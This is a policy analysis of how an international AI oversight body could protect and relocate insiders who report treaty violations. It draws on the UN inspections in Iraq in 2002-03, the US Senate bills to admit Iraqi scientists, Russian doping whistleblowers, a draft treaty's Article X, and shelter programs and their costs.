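A program must get a family out of the country before it can offer them a choice of safe cities. International inspectors came closest to having the power to move families abroad in Iraq in 2002, when the UN Security Council authorized them to interview Iraqis abroad and help the interviewees' families travel. The inspectors held this power for 130 days and apparently never used it.

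### Paragraph 5 of Resolution 1441

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on November 8, 2002, after four years without inspections. UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, would search for missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and the IAEA would search for nuclear weapons. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gave both private access to anyone they wanted to interview. Under paragraph 5, they could hold interviews "inside or outside of Iraq" and "facilitate the travel" of interviewees and their relatives. Paragraph 7 entitled them to the names of everyone who had worked on Iraq's banned weapons.

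The United States had wanted stronger wording. Its draft said interviews "shall occur" without Iraqi observers (quoted in Institute for Science and International Security, 2002), but the final text let the inspectors decide. Neither version required scientists to leave Iraq or other countries to let them stay.

### Why Washington wanted it and Blix resisted

American officials thought Iraqi scientists would tell the truth only if Saddam Hussein could not reach them or their families, and President George W. Bush made this argument in a speech a month before the vote. The officials also had some reason to think defectors would be useful. Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 had led Iraq to hand over half a million pages of documents, and in the summer of 2001 the Americans had persuaded two Iraqi diplomats at the UN to defect.

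In December 2002 the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to court defectors aggressively, and some American officials wanted to take weapons experts out of Iraq by force, according to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*. Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, replied that his inspectors would not "abduct anybody" and were not "a defection agency".

Blix did not object to interviews. A week after the vote, he told reporters that most past interviews in Iraq had gone rather well, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. He worried about how the UN would choose the scientists and relatives and get them out, and complained that Washington had not told him how.

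He also had to protect UNMOVIC's independence. UNSCOM had borrowed most of its staff from governments, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM had been under American influence. If UNMOVIC had flown scientists out and they had ended up with the CIA, Iraq could have repeated that accusation against UNMOVIC.

Blix was also cautious about what defectors said. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, given in June 2003, he said that inspectors had visited many sites on the advice of intelligence agencies, which had learned of many of them from defectors. The inspectors found something in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. An Iraqi engineer known as "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany, described mobile germ-weapons laboratories that he admitted in 2011 he had made up.

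These were good reasons to check what defectors said, but people in Baghdad still could not be counted on to speak freely in interviews. In an UNMOVIC briefing to the Security Council on March 7, 2003, Blix conceded that it was hard to rule out undue influence on anyone interviewed inside Iraq.

### Why nobody went abroad

In January 2003 UNMOVIC planned to invite Iraqi scientists to Cyprus for interviews within days, according to TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*. Cyprus had agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant anyone asylum. Britain and the United States had offered to take the scientists, so a family would have had to fly to Cyprus relying on another country's promise to take them in.

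Iraq then effectively ruled out the trips, *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) reported that month. Under the resolution, obstruction could count as a further breach and lead to war. But Iraq did not need to close the border if the scientists declined to go, and most would not even talk to inspectors alone in Baghdad.

In the three months to the end of February 2003, inspectors asked 28 people for interviews in Baghdad without Iraqi officials present, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). All 28 refused at first, but three changed their minds after Iraq promised in January to "encourage" people to accept. By March 7 the inspectors had asked 38 people and 10 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives a final count of 14 private interviews out of 54 requests.

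The IAEA had similar trouble. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the IAEA's account of interviews with 17 people, who at first insisted on having an Iraqi official in the room. Later they agreed to meet inspectors alone but asked for the interviews to be taped. Only two eventually spoke in private without a recording.

An Iraqi scientist had good reason to want an official or a tape recorder in the room, so that he could prove he hadn't given anything away if the security service later accused him. He had no such proof after a private interview, and a trip abroad would have looked much worse. His wife and children might have come with him, but his brothers and cousins would have stayed in Iraq. An IAEA inspector was even more doubtful. In an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, he said he thought people interviewed abroad would still not have spoken freely, because they would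 have left their whole family behind.

The IAEA had settled the arrangements for interviews abroad by the time inspections stopped. UNMOVIC was still working on its arrangements at the end of February, and on March 7 Blix said he would request such interviews "shortly". The inspectors left Iraq eleven days later, just before the American invasion.

With more time, UNMOVIC might have persuaded someone to be interviewed abroad. More people were accepting private interviews in early March, and Blix later called interviews the most promising line of inquiry he had left. But Iraq was facing an invasion and had started encouraging people to talk, which few governments accused of hiding a data center would do. Even then, three in four of the people UNMOVIC asked did not give a private interview in Baghdad.

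### The bill to admit Iraqi scientists

Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter introduced a bill in October 2002 to admit up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families to the United States. It would have given them a permanent home, which the resolution did not provide. The Senate approved the bill by voice vote just before adjourning for the year, according to Fox News' *Bill Gives Iraq Scientists Safe Haven*, but the House did not act.

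The senators tried again with the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (U.S. Senate, 2003). To qualify, a scientist had to have worked on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, hold critical, reliable information about them, and be in danger for sharing it. The attorney general would decide, in coordination with the secretary of state and the CIA director, and no court could review the decision.

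The bill covered the scientists' parents and married children as well as their spouses, and none of these relatives counted toward the 500 places. Section 7 of the CIA Act, by contrast, covers only immediate family and counts them toward its annual limit of 100. The scientists would have had to accept conditions much like those of the S visa, including regular reports on their whereabouts and a waiver of most rights to fight deportation. The bill let the attorney general later make them permanent residents but did not require it.

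The scientist also had to give the information to the American government. Talking to UN inspectors was optional, since the bill required only that the person "may be willing" to do so. The inspectors could have found a source and arranged the flight, and the person could then have become an American source, as Blix feared.

The Senate passed the second bill on March 20, one day after the American attack began, as The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* noted. The inspectors had left by then, and the House never passed this bill either.

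### The doping whistleblowers

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the drug-testing rules for international sport, has relied on insiders from a hostile state even though it had no power to move them. Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife, Yuliya, ran the 800 meters for Russia and took banned drugs. In 2010, Vitaly began telling WADA about state-supported doping. WADA lacked clear authority to run its own investigations until 2015, so its chief investigator put the couple in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a journalist at the German broadcaster ARD.

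Yuliya secretly recorded coaches and athletes. The couple left Russia with their young son shortly before ARD broadcast the recordings in December 2014. They could leave as ordinary travelers because the authorities did not yet know what they had done. They lived first in Germany and then at undisclosed addresses in the United States. It is unclear who covered most of their early costs. The International Olympic Committee refused to let Yuliya compete at the 2016 Rio Games, citing her own doping record, but later gave her a training scholarship and hired Vitaly as a consultant.

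In August 2016, somebody used Yuliya's password to enter the WADA database where athletes record their whereabouts for testers, and the family moved again. An AI body could expose a source in the same way if it kept their new address in a system built for another purpose.

Grigory Rodchenkov ran the Moscow laboratory that tested athletes for doping, and helped swap their dirty urine samples for clean ones at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. He resigned in November 2015, after a World Anti-Doping Agency commission accused him of destroying samples. Bryan Fogel, an American filmmaker who was making a documentary with him, paid for his flight to Los Angeles and found him somewhere to live. American authorities later took over his protection. His wife and children stayed in Russia.

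President Vladimir Putin suggested in 2017 that the FBI was controlling Rodchenkov and perhaps drugging him. WADA's investigators could answer this well because they had also found scratches on the sample bottles and impossible levels of salt in some of the urine. But in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes because the evidence against each was insufficient. The engineer would also need evidence that does not depend on her word.

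WADA adopted a whistleblower policy in 2016 and opened a secure reporting channel, Speak Up, in 2017. Since 2021, its code has made it an offense for athletes, coaches and others it covers to threaten or retaliate against someone who reports doping. These changes help people who stay in sport. But WADA cannot issue visas, so whistleblowers who flee abroad, as the Stepanovs did, would still need a government to admit them.

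### Article X of the draft treaty

The most detailed AI proposal is a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The treaty would create an inspection agency, the ISIA. Article X covers informants and surprise inspections.

The draft protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the agency or a member state credible information about a violation, and it specifically mentions undeclared data centers. Employees, suppliers and contractors all qualify. Members must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and "restriction of movement". They must also offer these people and their families "asylum or humanitarian protection", provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit.

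Article X requires countries to take people in, which Resolution 1441 did not. But it does not expressly let inspectors call a worker abroad, a power that inspectors in Iraq had under the resolution.

| | Resolution 1441 | Senate bill of 2003 | Article X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whom to move | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | Attorney general, with the secretary of state and CIA director | Not specified |
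| Who must admit them | Nobody | Nobody; admission was discretionary | All members, with no way to divide the cases |
| Relatives | Family members | Spouse, children, parents and other approved relatives | Families; the position of close associates is unclear |
| Quota or limit | None | 500 scientists, plus relatives | None |
| Who pays | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| New identity | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

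Without a rule for dividing cases among members, the duty to offer asylum could go unmet, because each member can wait for another to act, as states do with the International Criminal Court's relocation agreements. "Humanitarian protection" is also vague. In some countries it means a temporary permit that officials can decline to renew, so the engineer could be protected for three years and then deported.

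Article X is also too broad. It does not require that a person be in danger, so a chip salesman in Geneva who passed on a sound tip could claim asylum for his family even if no one had threatened him. Governments would probably respond by reading "credible" very narrowly, which would hurt people like the engineer. UNMOVIC concluded from its experience that inspectors need as specific a mandate as circumstances allow, because both sides will exploit loose wording. States would more readily accept a clause limited to people facing serious harm, with a named panel to decide who qualifies, and they would have less room to evade it.

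The hardest case is a government that refuses to let an insider leave. Under Article X that would be retaliation, which violates the treaty. But the government could say that it had arrested her for theft, or that she had never asked to leave, and she would be in a cell while the agency disputed this. A safe-conduct document works only if border guards honor it. Ecuador granted Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, asylum in its London embassy in 2012, but Britain refused him safe passage to the airport, and he stayed in the embassy until police arrested him in 2019.

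The inspection rules could even make the engineer's escape harder. Once the agency calls a surprise inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site, and officials "from a signatory Party or the ISIA" may inspect people leaving it. That wording does not exclude officials of the accused country, so her own government could search her under the treaty's authority as she leaves with the photographs on her phone. She and her family should therefore be abroad before the agency calls an inspection. Ideally, they would leave before its Executive Council votes on one, because member states would discuss her information there.

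### Other AI proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The paper proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and ban some research. Members would check training mainly by tracking AI chips. Insiders would matter more for the research ban, because a small team doing banned research is much harder to detect from outside than a building full of chips.

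Having the United States and China lead the agreement would also complicate asylum. A Chinese engineer would naturally seek refuge in the United States, while an American one might have to seek it in China or a neutral country. Each government would be sheltering people its main partner considered traitors, and either might sacrifice an informant to save the agreement. Naming several smaller host countries in advance would be safer.

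The Oxford Martin report by Harack, Trager and colleagues focuses more on technical ways for a state to show what its declared data centers are doing. If those methods worked well, inspectors would need fewer informants at declared sites, but they would still need people like the engineer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is optimistic about how quickly asylum guarantees could be set up. The Iraqi record partly supports this, since the IAEA settled its arrangements for interviews abroad in about four months. But the Senate passed its second bill five months after the first was introduced, and the House never passed it. Completing the paperwork also would not have persuaded a frightened scientist to go abroad.

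Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, and the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. No AI law or international agreement now in force appears to require a state to admit a foreigner who reports a violation.

### Hiding one source among many

A treaty could combine the powers inspectors had in Iraq with Article X's duty to grant asylum. Inspectors could demand staff lists, as they could under paragraph 7, and invite 40 workers a year abroad with their households for routine interviews. If the engineer had already sent an anonymous tip, inspectors could invite her along with 39 people who had told them nothing. The 40 should come from many of her company's sites, because inviting only workers from the hidden data center would reveal that inspectors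 knew about it.

Taking forty staff abroad each year with households of four would mean flying out 160 people and perhaps finding homes for a few of them. The government could threaten all forty before they left, or keep some relatives at home. It could also leave the engineer off the staff list, as Iraq did with some of its people in December 2002.

If the government refused to let anyone travel, the insider still couldn't leave. But Blix argued that a government with something to hide will usually deny access rather than be caught, and that the denial is a warning. If the government stopped forty workers at the airport, inspectors would have that warning, and the government still wouldn't know which of them had talked.

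## Whether an international AI body could run or borrow a program

An engineer who reports a violation and flees abroad with her family needs a country to take them in. An international AI body would have no territory, police force or citizenship to offer, so a state would have to provide part of their protection, however much money the body had.

### What the body could do alone

The body's staff could assess most threats themselves. They would know what the engineer had reported and could estimate how many of her colleagues had seen the same records, but they would not know whether the security service had started looking for her. A friendly intelligence agency might know, but asking it would reveal that the body had a source.

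The body could rent an apartment as an emergency shelter, provided the country let the family in and the local police would answer a call. The family might need it for months. In the year to September 2024, the International Criminal Court waited an average of 36 days for replies to requests its Registry sent from headquarters, not counting those that had received no reply.

Providing an income is the simplest part, since the body needs only a budget and a bank. Payments should not carry the body's name, so they should come from a trustee or a foundation with an inconspicuous name.

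Only a state can grant residence. A state must also provide the essential parts of an identity change, because passports, birth records and tax numbers come from public registries. Specialists at an international AI body could write the engineer's cover story and pay for a course that gives her a real qualification in her new name. To protect her family over the long term, they could watch for leaks of the family's details and organize a second move, but they could not arrest a suspect or search his car.

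The draft treaty's *Article X* splits the work similarly. Member states admit and move people, while the inspection agency runs confidential reporting channels that people can use anonymously. The article also requires each member to set up a domestic reporting channel that connects to the agency's. In the engineer's country, the government she is accusing would run that channel, so someone would have to warn her not to use it.

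### Headquarters and travel papers

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organization and the state that hosts its offices. It usually bars local police from entering the building without the organization's consent and requires the state to admit staff and official visitors. It does not let the organization grant residence. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States requires the UN to prevent its New York headquarters from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest or extradition.

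The host can also refuse entry to a visitor it objects to. In 1988 the United States denied a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, so the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. An AI body should therefore negotiate a clause requiring its host to admit anyone the body's protection officer names, with their household, for a fixed period such as 180 days. The clause should also forbid the host to send them back to the country they have accused.

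A headquarters agreement binds only one state. The International Criminal Court has a wider agreement on its privileges and immunities, but some of the court's member states have not joined it. When staff travel to those countries, the Registry has to send a diplomatic note asking for legal protection.

The UN issues its officials a travel document called a laissez-passer, and can give other people a certificate that they are traveling on UN business. Neither gives the holder a right to live anywhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross issues an emergency travel document for a single journey to people who have no valid passport, but the destination must agree to admit them and the country they are in must let them leave. A similar document could help the engineer if her government canceled her passport while she was in transit, but it would not get her past her own country's border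 guards.

Official status may not get a witness out of her country either. A UN human rights body had asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, to write a report, but in the late 1980s his government stopped him from traveling to Geneva. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that he had the legal protection of a UN expert, even against his own government. He was still in Romania when that government fell a week later.

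### Claims against the body

If the body stopped paying the engineer, its legal immunity would probably block her from suing, much as secrecy blocked the Does' lawsuit. But the body would have a good reason to want immunity, because without it a judge in the accused country could order the body to name its source.

The convention on the UN's immunity requires the UN to provide some other way to settle private claims, but claimants have struggled to make it do so. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider victims' claims for compensation, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1999 that judges deciding whether an international organization is immune should consider whether the claimant has a reasonable alternative to suing it. But in a 2013 case about the Srebrenica massacre, the court held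 that the UN kept its immunity even if the claimants had no alternative.

The body's founding treaty should therefore name a tribunal to hear protected people's complaints. The body would not need to create a new court, because many international organizations already let employees take pay disputes to an administrative tribunal whose judges are independent of management. The treaty could let such a tribunal hear disputes over protection agreements too.

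### Four designs

| Design | What the body would do | What it would still need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own program | Run every case with its own protection staff | Residence, documents and police from a host state | High fixed costs for a few families |
| Relocation agreements | Choose families and pay their costs | States that accept people after signing | Each state can refuse each family |
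| Paid referral to national programs | Find the AI reporter and pay a national police unit | National laws that cover people who are not witnesses in a criminal case | The unit may share what it learns with its country's intelligence service |
| Grants through shelter groups | Fund groups that already host threatened activists | Visas, then a permanent home | Stays last months, and families need years |

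Running its own program would let the body control who learned the engineer's name and how quickly staff acted. But answering one emergency phone at all hours takes about five people, even in a year when nobody calls. A team that handled ten families a year would also get little practice at emergencies.

Relocation agreements would cost an AI body less, but the International Criminal Court's experience shows that states can sign them and never accept anyone. The body could ask for a more specific promise. For example, a state might commit to accepting one family every two years, name the ministry that will issue the residence permits, and have 14 days to object to a particular family on security grounds. Fewer states would sign, but eight that reliably accept families would be more useful than 24 that might all refuse.

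The body could pay a national witness protection program to take the people it refers. This would give it access to officers who already know how to hide people, without the fixed costs of a new program. The obstacle is eligibility, because an American prosecutor would need a trial to request protection for someone who reports a violation, and British law would require that person to live in Britain first. A willing country would probably have to amend its law to admit the people referred.

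The body would do best to combine these designs. Relocation agreements could provide residence, a paid national unit could handle documents and police protection, and a shelter group could look after the family for the first months. The body would then need only a small staff to assess threats, manage the money and stay in touch with each family. The drawback is that more people in more offices would know about each case.

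### What shelter groups for rights defenders offer

ProtectDefenders.eu is an EU-funded consortium of human rights groups that helps activists, journalists and others at risk because of their human rights work. According to its *Never Alone* (2026), it directly supported more than 10,460 people in its latest year, but its temporary relocation program supported only 72 defenders and 62 relatives. Another 308 emergency grants went toward urgent or temporary moves, and only five went toward permanent ones.

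Spain and the Netherlands received the most relocated people. The relocations seem to help while they last, since 85% of the defenders reported a notable decrease in threats. But the consortium estimates that it can meet less than 20% of the legitimate requests it receives, and often only in part. If an AI body sent families without providing new money, those families would take places from other people in danger.

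ProtectDefenders.eu gives small grants for temporary relocation. According to its guidelines for applicants, *Directrices para las solicitudes de subvención del Programa de Reubicación Temporal* (2021), the maximum is €60,000 per defender and the average grant is much lower. Grants last up to 12 months, with a possible six-month extension. In richer countries, someone else must pay at least 30% of the cost. A sample budget for one person for five months comes to €6,125, including €350 a month for housing.

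Emergency grants are smaller still. The consortium caps them at €10,000, according to ProtectDefenders.eu's *Urgent helpdesk*. ECPMF's *What is covered?* describes grants of up to €7,500 from Front Line Defenders, another rights group. These can pay for transport and three months of rent and living expenses, but they do not cover visas, armed guards or people already in exile.

Shelter City, a network that hosts defenders, also offers only short stays. Fourteen Dutch cities were due to take part from March 2026, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Posts Tagged ‘temporary relief’*. The conditions in the same blog's *Posts Tagged ‘Shelter City network’* limit stays to three months and require guests to be "willing and able to return" home afterward, which the engineer could not honestly agree to.

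She might not qualify for ProtectDefenders.eu either, because her danger would have to come from human rights work, and reporting an undeclared data center may not count. According to its guidelines, a bank or Western Union transfer will also name the consortium as the sender, so a clerk handling a payment to a foreign family could guess why the family had come.

Still, these groups know how to receive frightened people, and they are not intelligence services. Their host organizations can include universities and companies, so a researcher could leave home with an ordinary fellowship invitation. An AI body could also pay for more places quite cheaply. ProtectDefenders.eu's *Call for proposals Shelter Initiatives Programme* (2023) offered up to €48,000 to start a shelter and €60,000 to expand one. These grants covered the guests' own costs only during a pilot.

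The body would need rules for handing cases over to a relocation program. *Collaboration Between Temporary Relocation Initiatives* (Schagen, 2020), which drew on 32 interviews with representatives of 18 relocation programs, recommended that programs make referrals part of their mandates and share guidelines on data protection and security. A group used to publicizing activists' cases would also have to keep an engineer's case confidential.

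Canada offers a model for moving people from a shelter to a permanent home. *Human rights defenders*, from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes a Canadian resettlement stream for defenders, the first of its kind, with the ProtectDefenders.eu consortium as implementing partner. Canada opened the stream in 2021 with 250 places a year, including relatives, and applicants had to be outside their own country already. An AI body could take the consortium's role by finding and vetting people, while the state kept the final decision and gave them permanent homes.

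### Ten reporters a year

Suppose the body admits ten AI reporters a year, each in a household of four, and supports every household for five years. Its caseload would grow by 40 people a year until it reached 200 people, or 50 households, in the fifth year (10 × 4 × 5 = 200). With households of six, like the engineer's, it would reach 300. With households of four that needed help for 20 years, it would reach 800.

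Published costs give a very wide range for a caseload of 200.

| Basis for the estimate | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectDefenders.eu's sample budget | 200 people × €14,700 | €2.9 million |
| ProtectDefenders.eu's maximum grant | 50 households × €60,000 | €3 million |
| American program, if it protects 700 people | 200 people × $197,000 | $39 million |
| American program, if it protects 300 people | 200 people × $460,000 | $92 million |

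The lowest figure is too low for most host countries. Few families could rent a home there for €350 a month, and the figure doesn't include police protection or identity change. The American figures are probably too high, since they include armored vehicles and other costs unrelated to these families.

A plausible budget for a small program lies between them. Giving 50 households $80,000 each would cost $4 million a year. Ten new moves at $50,000 each would add $500,000, and 25 staff at $150,000 each would add $3.75 million. Guarding one household around the clock would add about $1.5 million, bringing the total to about $9.75 million. These figures are assumptions, and the total depends heavily on how much income the program replaces. Matching the median pay that Ganz and Koch report for engineers at Anthropic would cost almost $28 million for 50 households, before any other expense.

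Finding places for families is a smaller problem in theory. The International Criminal Court has relocation agreements with 24 states. If the same number of states each took one family of four a year, they would receive 96 people, more than twice the intake of 40. Even if each state took one family every two years, there would be enough places. In practice, the families would not be spread so evenly, because some states would be unsafe for a particular family and others would have no work for a specialist in data center cooling.

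### When the accused state is a major funder

The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, so many serious reports would probably concern one of those two countries. The two countries are also the largest contributors to the UN's regular budget for 2025–2027, with the United States assessed 22% and China about 20%. If an AI body divided its costs the same way, either country could cut off about a fifth of its income after an embarrassing report.

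An outside trust that holds each family's income in advance would protect families already admitted. If the program admitted ten households a year and set aside five years of income for each at $80,000 a year, members would have to pay in $4 million every year.

Funders will still want to see the accounts, but with so few families, the accounts could expose someone. If spending on emergency moves jumps in the month after an inspection, the accused government will know the tip came from an insider. The body should publish totals covering several years and let a small audit panel check individual cases.

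Choosing a host country is also difficult because, if a rival takes in an engineer from the accused country, the accused government can claim the engineer was spying for that rival. Edward Snowden's case shows how long such suspicion can last. In 2013 Snowden, an American contractor who had given journalists secret documents about US surveillance, was stranded at a Moscow airport after his government canceled his passport. He asked about 20 countries for asylum and ended up staying in Russia. He says he never planned to live there, but critics still cite his life in Russia as a reason to doubt his motives.

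Journalists could check the documents Snowden had given them no matter where he lived, but an engineer's evidence would be more vulnerable if inspectors had not yet visited the site. An international body that sent the engineer to her government's rival would also weaken its claim to be neutral.

### China's limits on travel by AI researchers

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had begun requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state companies, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decided whom the new restrictions covered by how important they thought a person was, as well as by rank or employer.

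By late September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, another Bloomberg report. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment. It was unclear whether the family rule applied to everyone on the list.

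China has openly announced separate rules that, since September 15, have let it bar citizens from leaving if officials consider them a danger to "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that people who engage in illegal activities abroad can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. A researcher who spoke to inspectors at a foreign conference and then flew home might not be able to leave again.

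These measures seem meant to stop technology from leaking, mainly to the United States, and nothing in the reports suggests that China wrote them with treaty inspections in mind. But they would block the easiest way out for someone reporting AI violations, which is to leave on a family holiday. A request for permission would alert officials before the family left. If officials let the researcher go but kept the children at home, the researcher would have a strong reason to return, as Shahram Amiri did.

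A cooling engineer might escape notice, since the reports mostly describe founders, executives and elite researchers. Inspectors could also look for people who have already left the country. Bloomberg suggested that the limits may push ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier in their careers. These people would need secure residence rather than help leaving secretly, though their knowledge of a site becomes less useful each year.

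An AI agreement that let inspectors invite workers abroad could also require members to approve the travel, making refusal a breach.

American researchers do not normally need permission to leave the country, but they would have difficulty finding a host country willing to resist an American extradition request.

### Choosing a third country

A third country could shelter the engineer without looking like the rival that gained from her evidence. Inspectors could interview her more easily there, and the accused government could more easily send her questions through them.

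The best host country for a witness would depend on whom she had accused. It should have courts that can stop her removal, police who can keep a secret, work she can do, and little trade or military aid to lose by taking her in. The body would need at least two groups of host countries, because a country that can resist pressure from China may depend on the United States for its defense.

Some small countries have accepted people whom a great power wanted back. The United States held 22 Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority from western China, at Guantánamo Bay. It would neither return them to China, which demanded them, nor settle them on the US mainland. Albania took five in 2006, and Bermuda took four and Palau six in 2009. Palau had less to lose than most because it recognized Taiwan instead of China. But many other governments declined, and the last three men did not leave Guantánamo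 until December 2013.

That record supports the objection that few countries would accept the risk. Even the United States took years to find homes for the Uyghurs. Snowden had no government searching on his behalf, and countries faced intense pressure not to help him. In July 2013, several European countries refused passage to the Bolivian president's plane because of a false rumor that Snowden was aboard, and it had to land in Vienna.

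Conditions have also worsened for people already looking for refuge. ProtectDefenders.eu reports fewer safe places near defenders' home countries and stricter visa rules in the EU and the United States. It also says governments now harass exiles in countries that used to be safe, including EU members.

An AI body could reduce the risk to each host state by having several states accept families at the same time without announcing who went where. It would then be harder for the accused government to single out one country to punish. Compensation could also help, although the International Criminal Court's unspent relocation fund suggests that money alone will not produce many places. The body would probably have a handful of dependable hosts, which would be enough for two or three families a year but could be far too few for ten families.

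### The case for anonymity and legal aid first

Most people who report AI violations would probably be better off staying where they are. A person whose name stays secret keeps their home and job, stays near relatives, and can send inspectors another tip later. An engineer's knowledge starts to go out of date once she relocates.

Anonymity and legal help are also cheaper. In the small program above, supporting one household for five years costs about $975,000, including its share of the staff. The same money would pay for nearly ten legal cases at an assumed $100,000 each. Where courts work, the law can strengthen those cases. Ganz and Koch want it to treat any punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation by default, and to allow criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch runs, already offers defense grants to AI insiders.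 It also lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information, so they can find out whether a worry is justified before taking any risk.

An AI body should therefore build a secure reporting channel before it hires protection officers. Its staff should be able to tell a source not to send a document that only a few people have seen, and they should reply promptly. Ganz and Koch point to the EU's whistleblower directive, which requires an acknowledgment within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They warn that people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen if they report.

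But these measures help least when the accused is a government that controls the courts and knows that only nine people could have made the report. Some of those people would not send even an anonymous tip unless they knew they could leave the country if they were identified. The body would need at least two or three states to agree to host sources before it accepted its first report, because a source can be identified in an afternoon and a request to a state can take more than a month.
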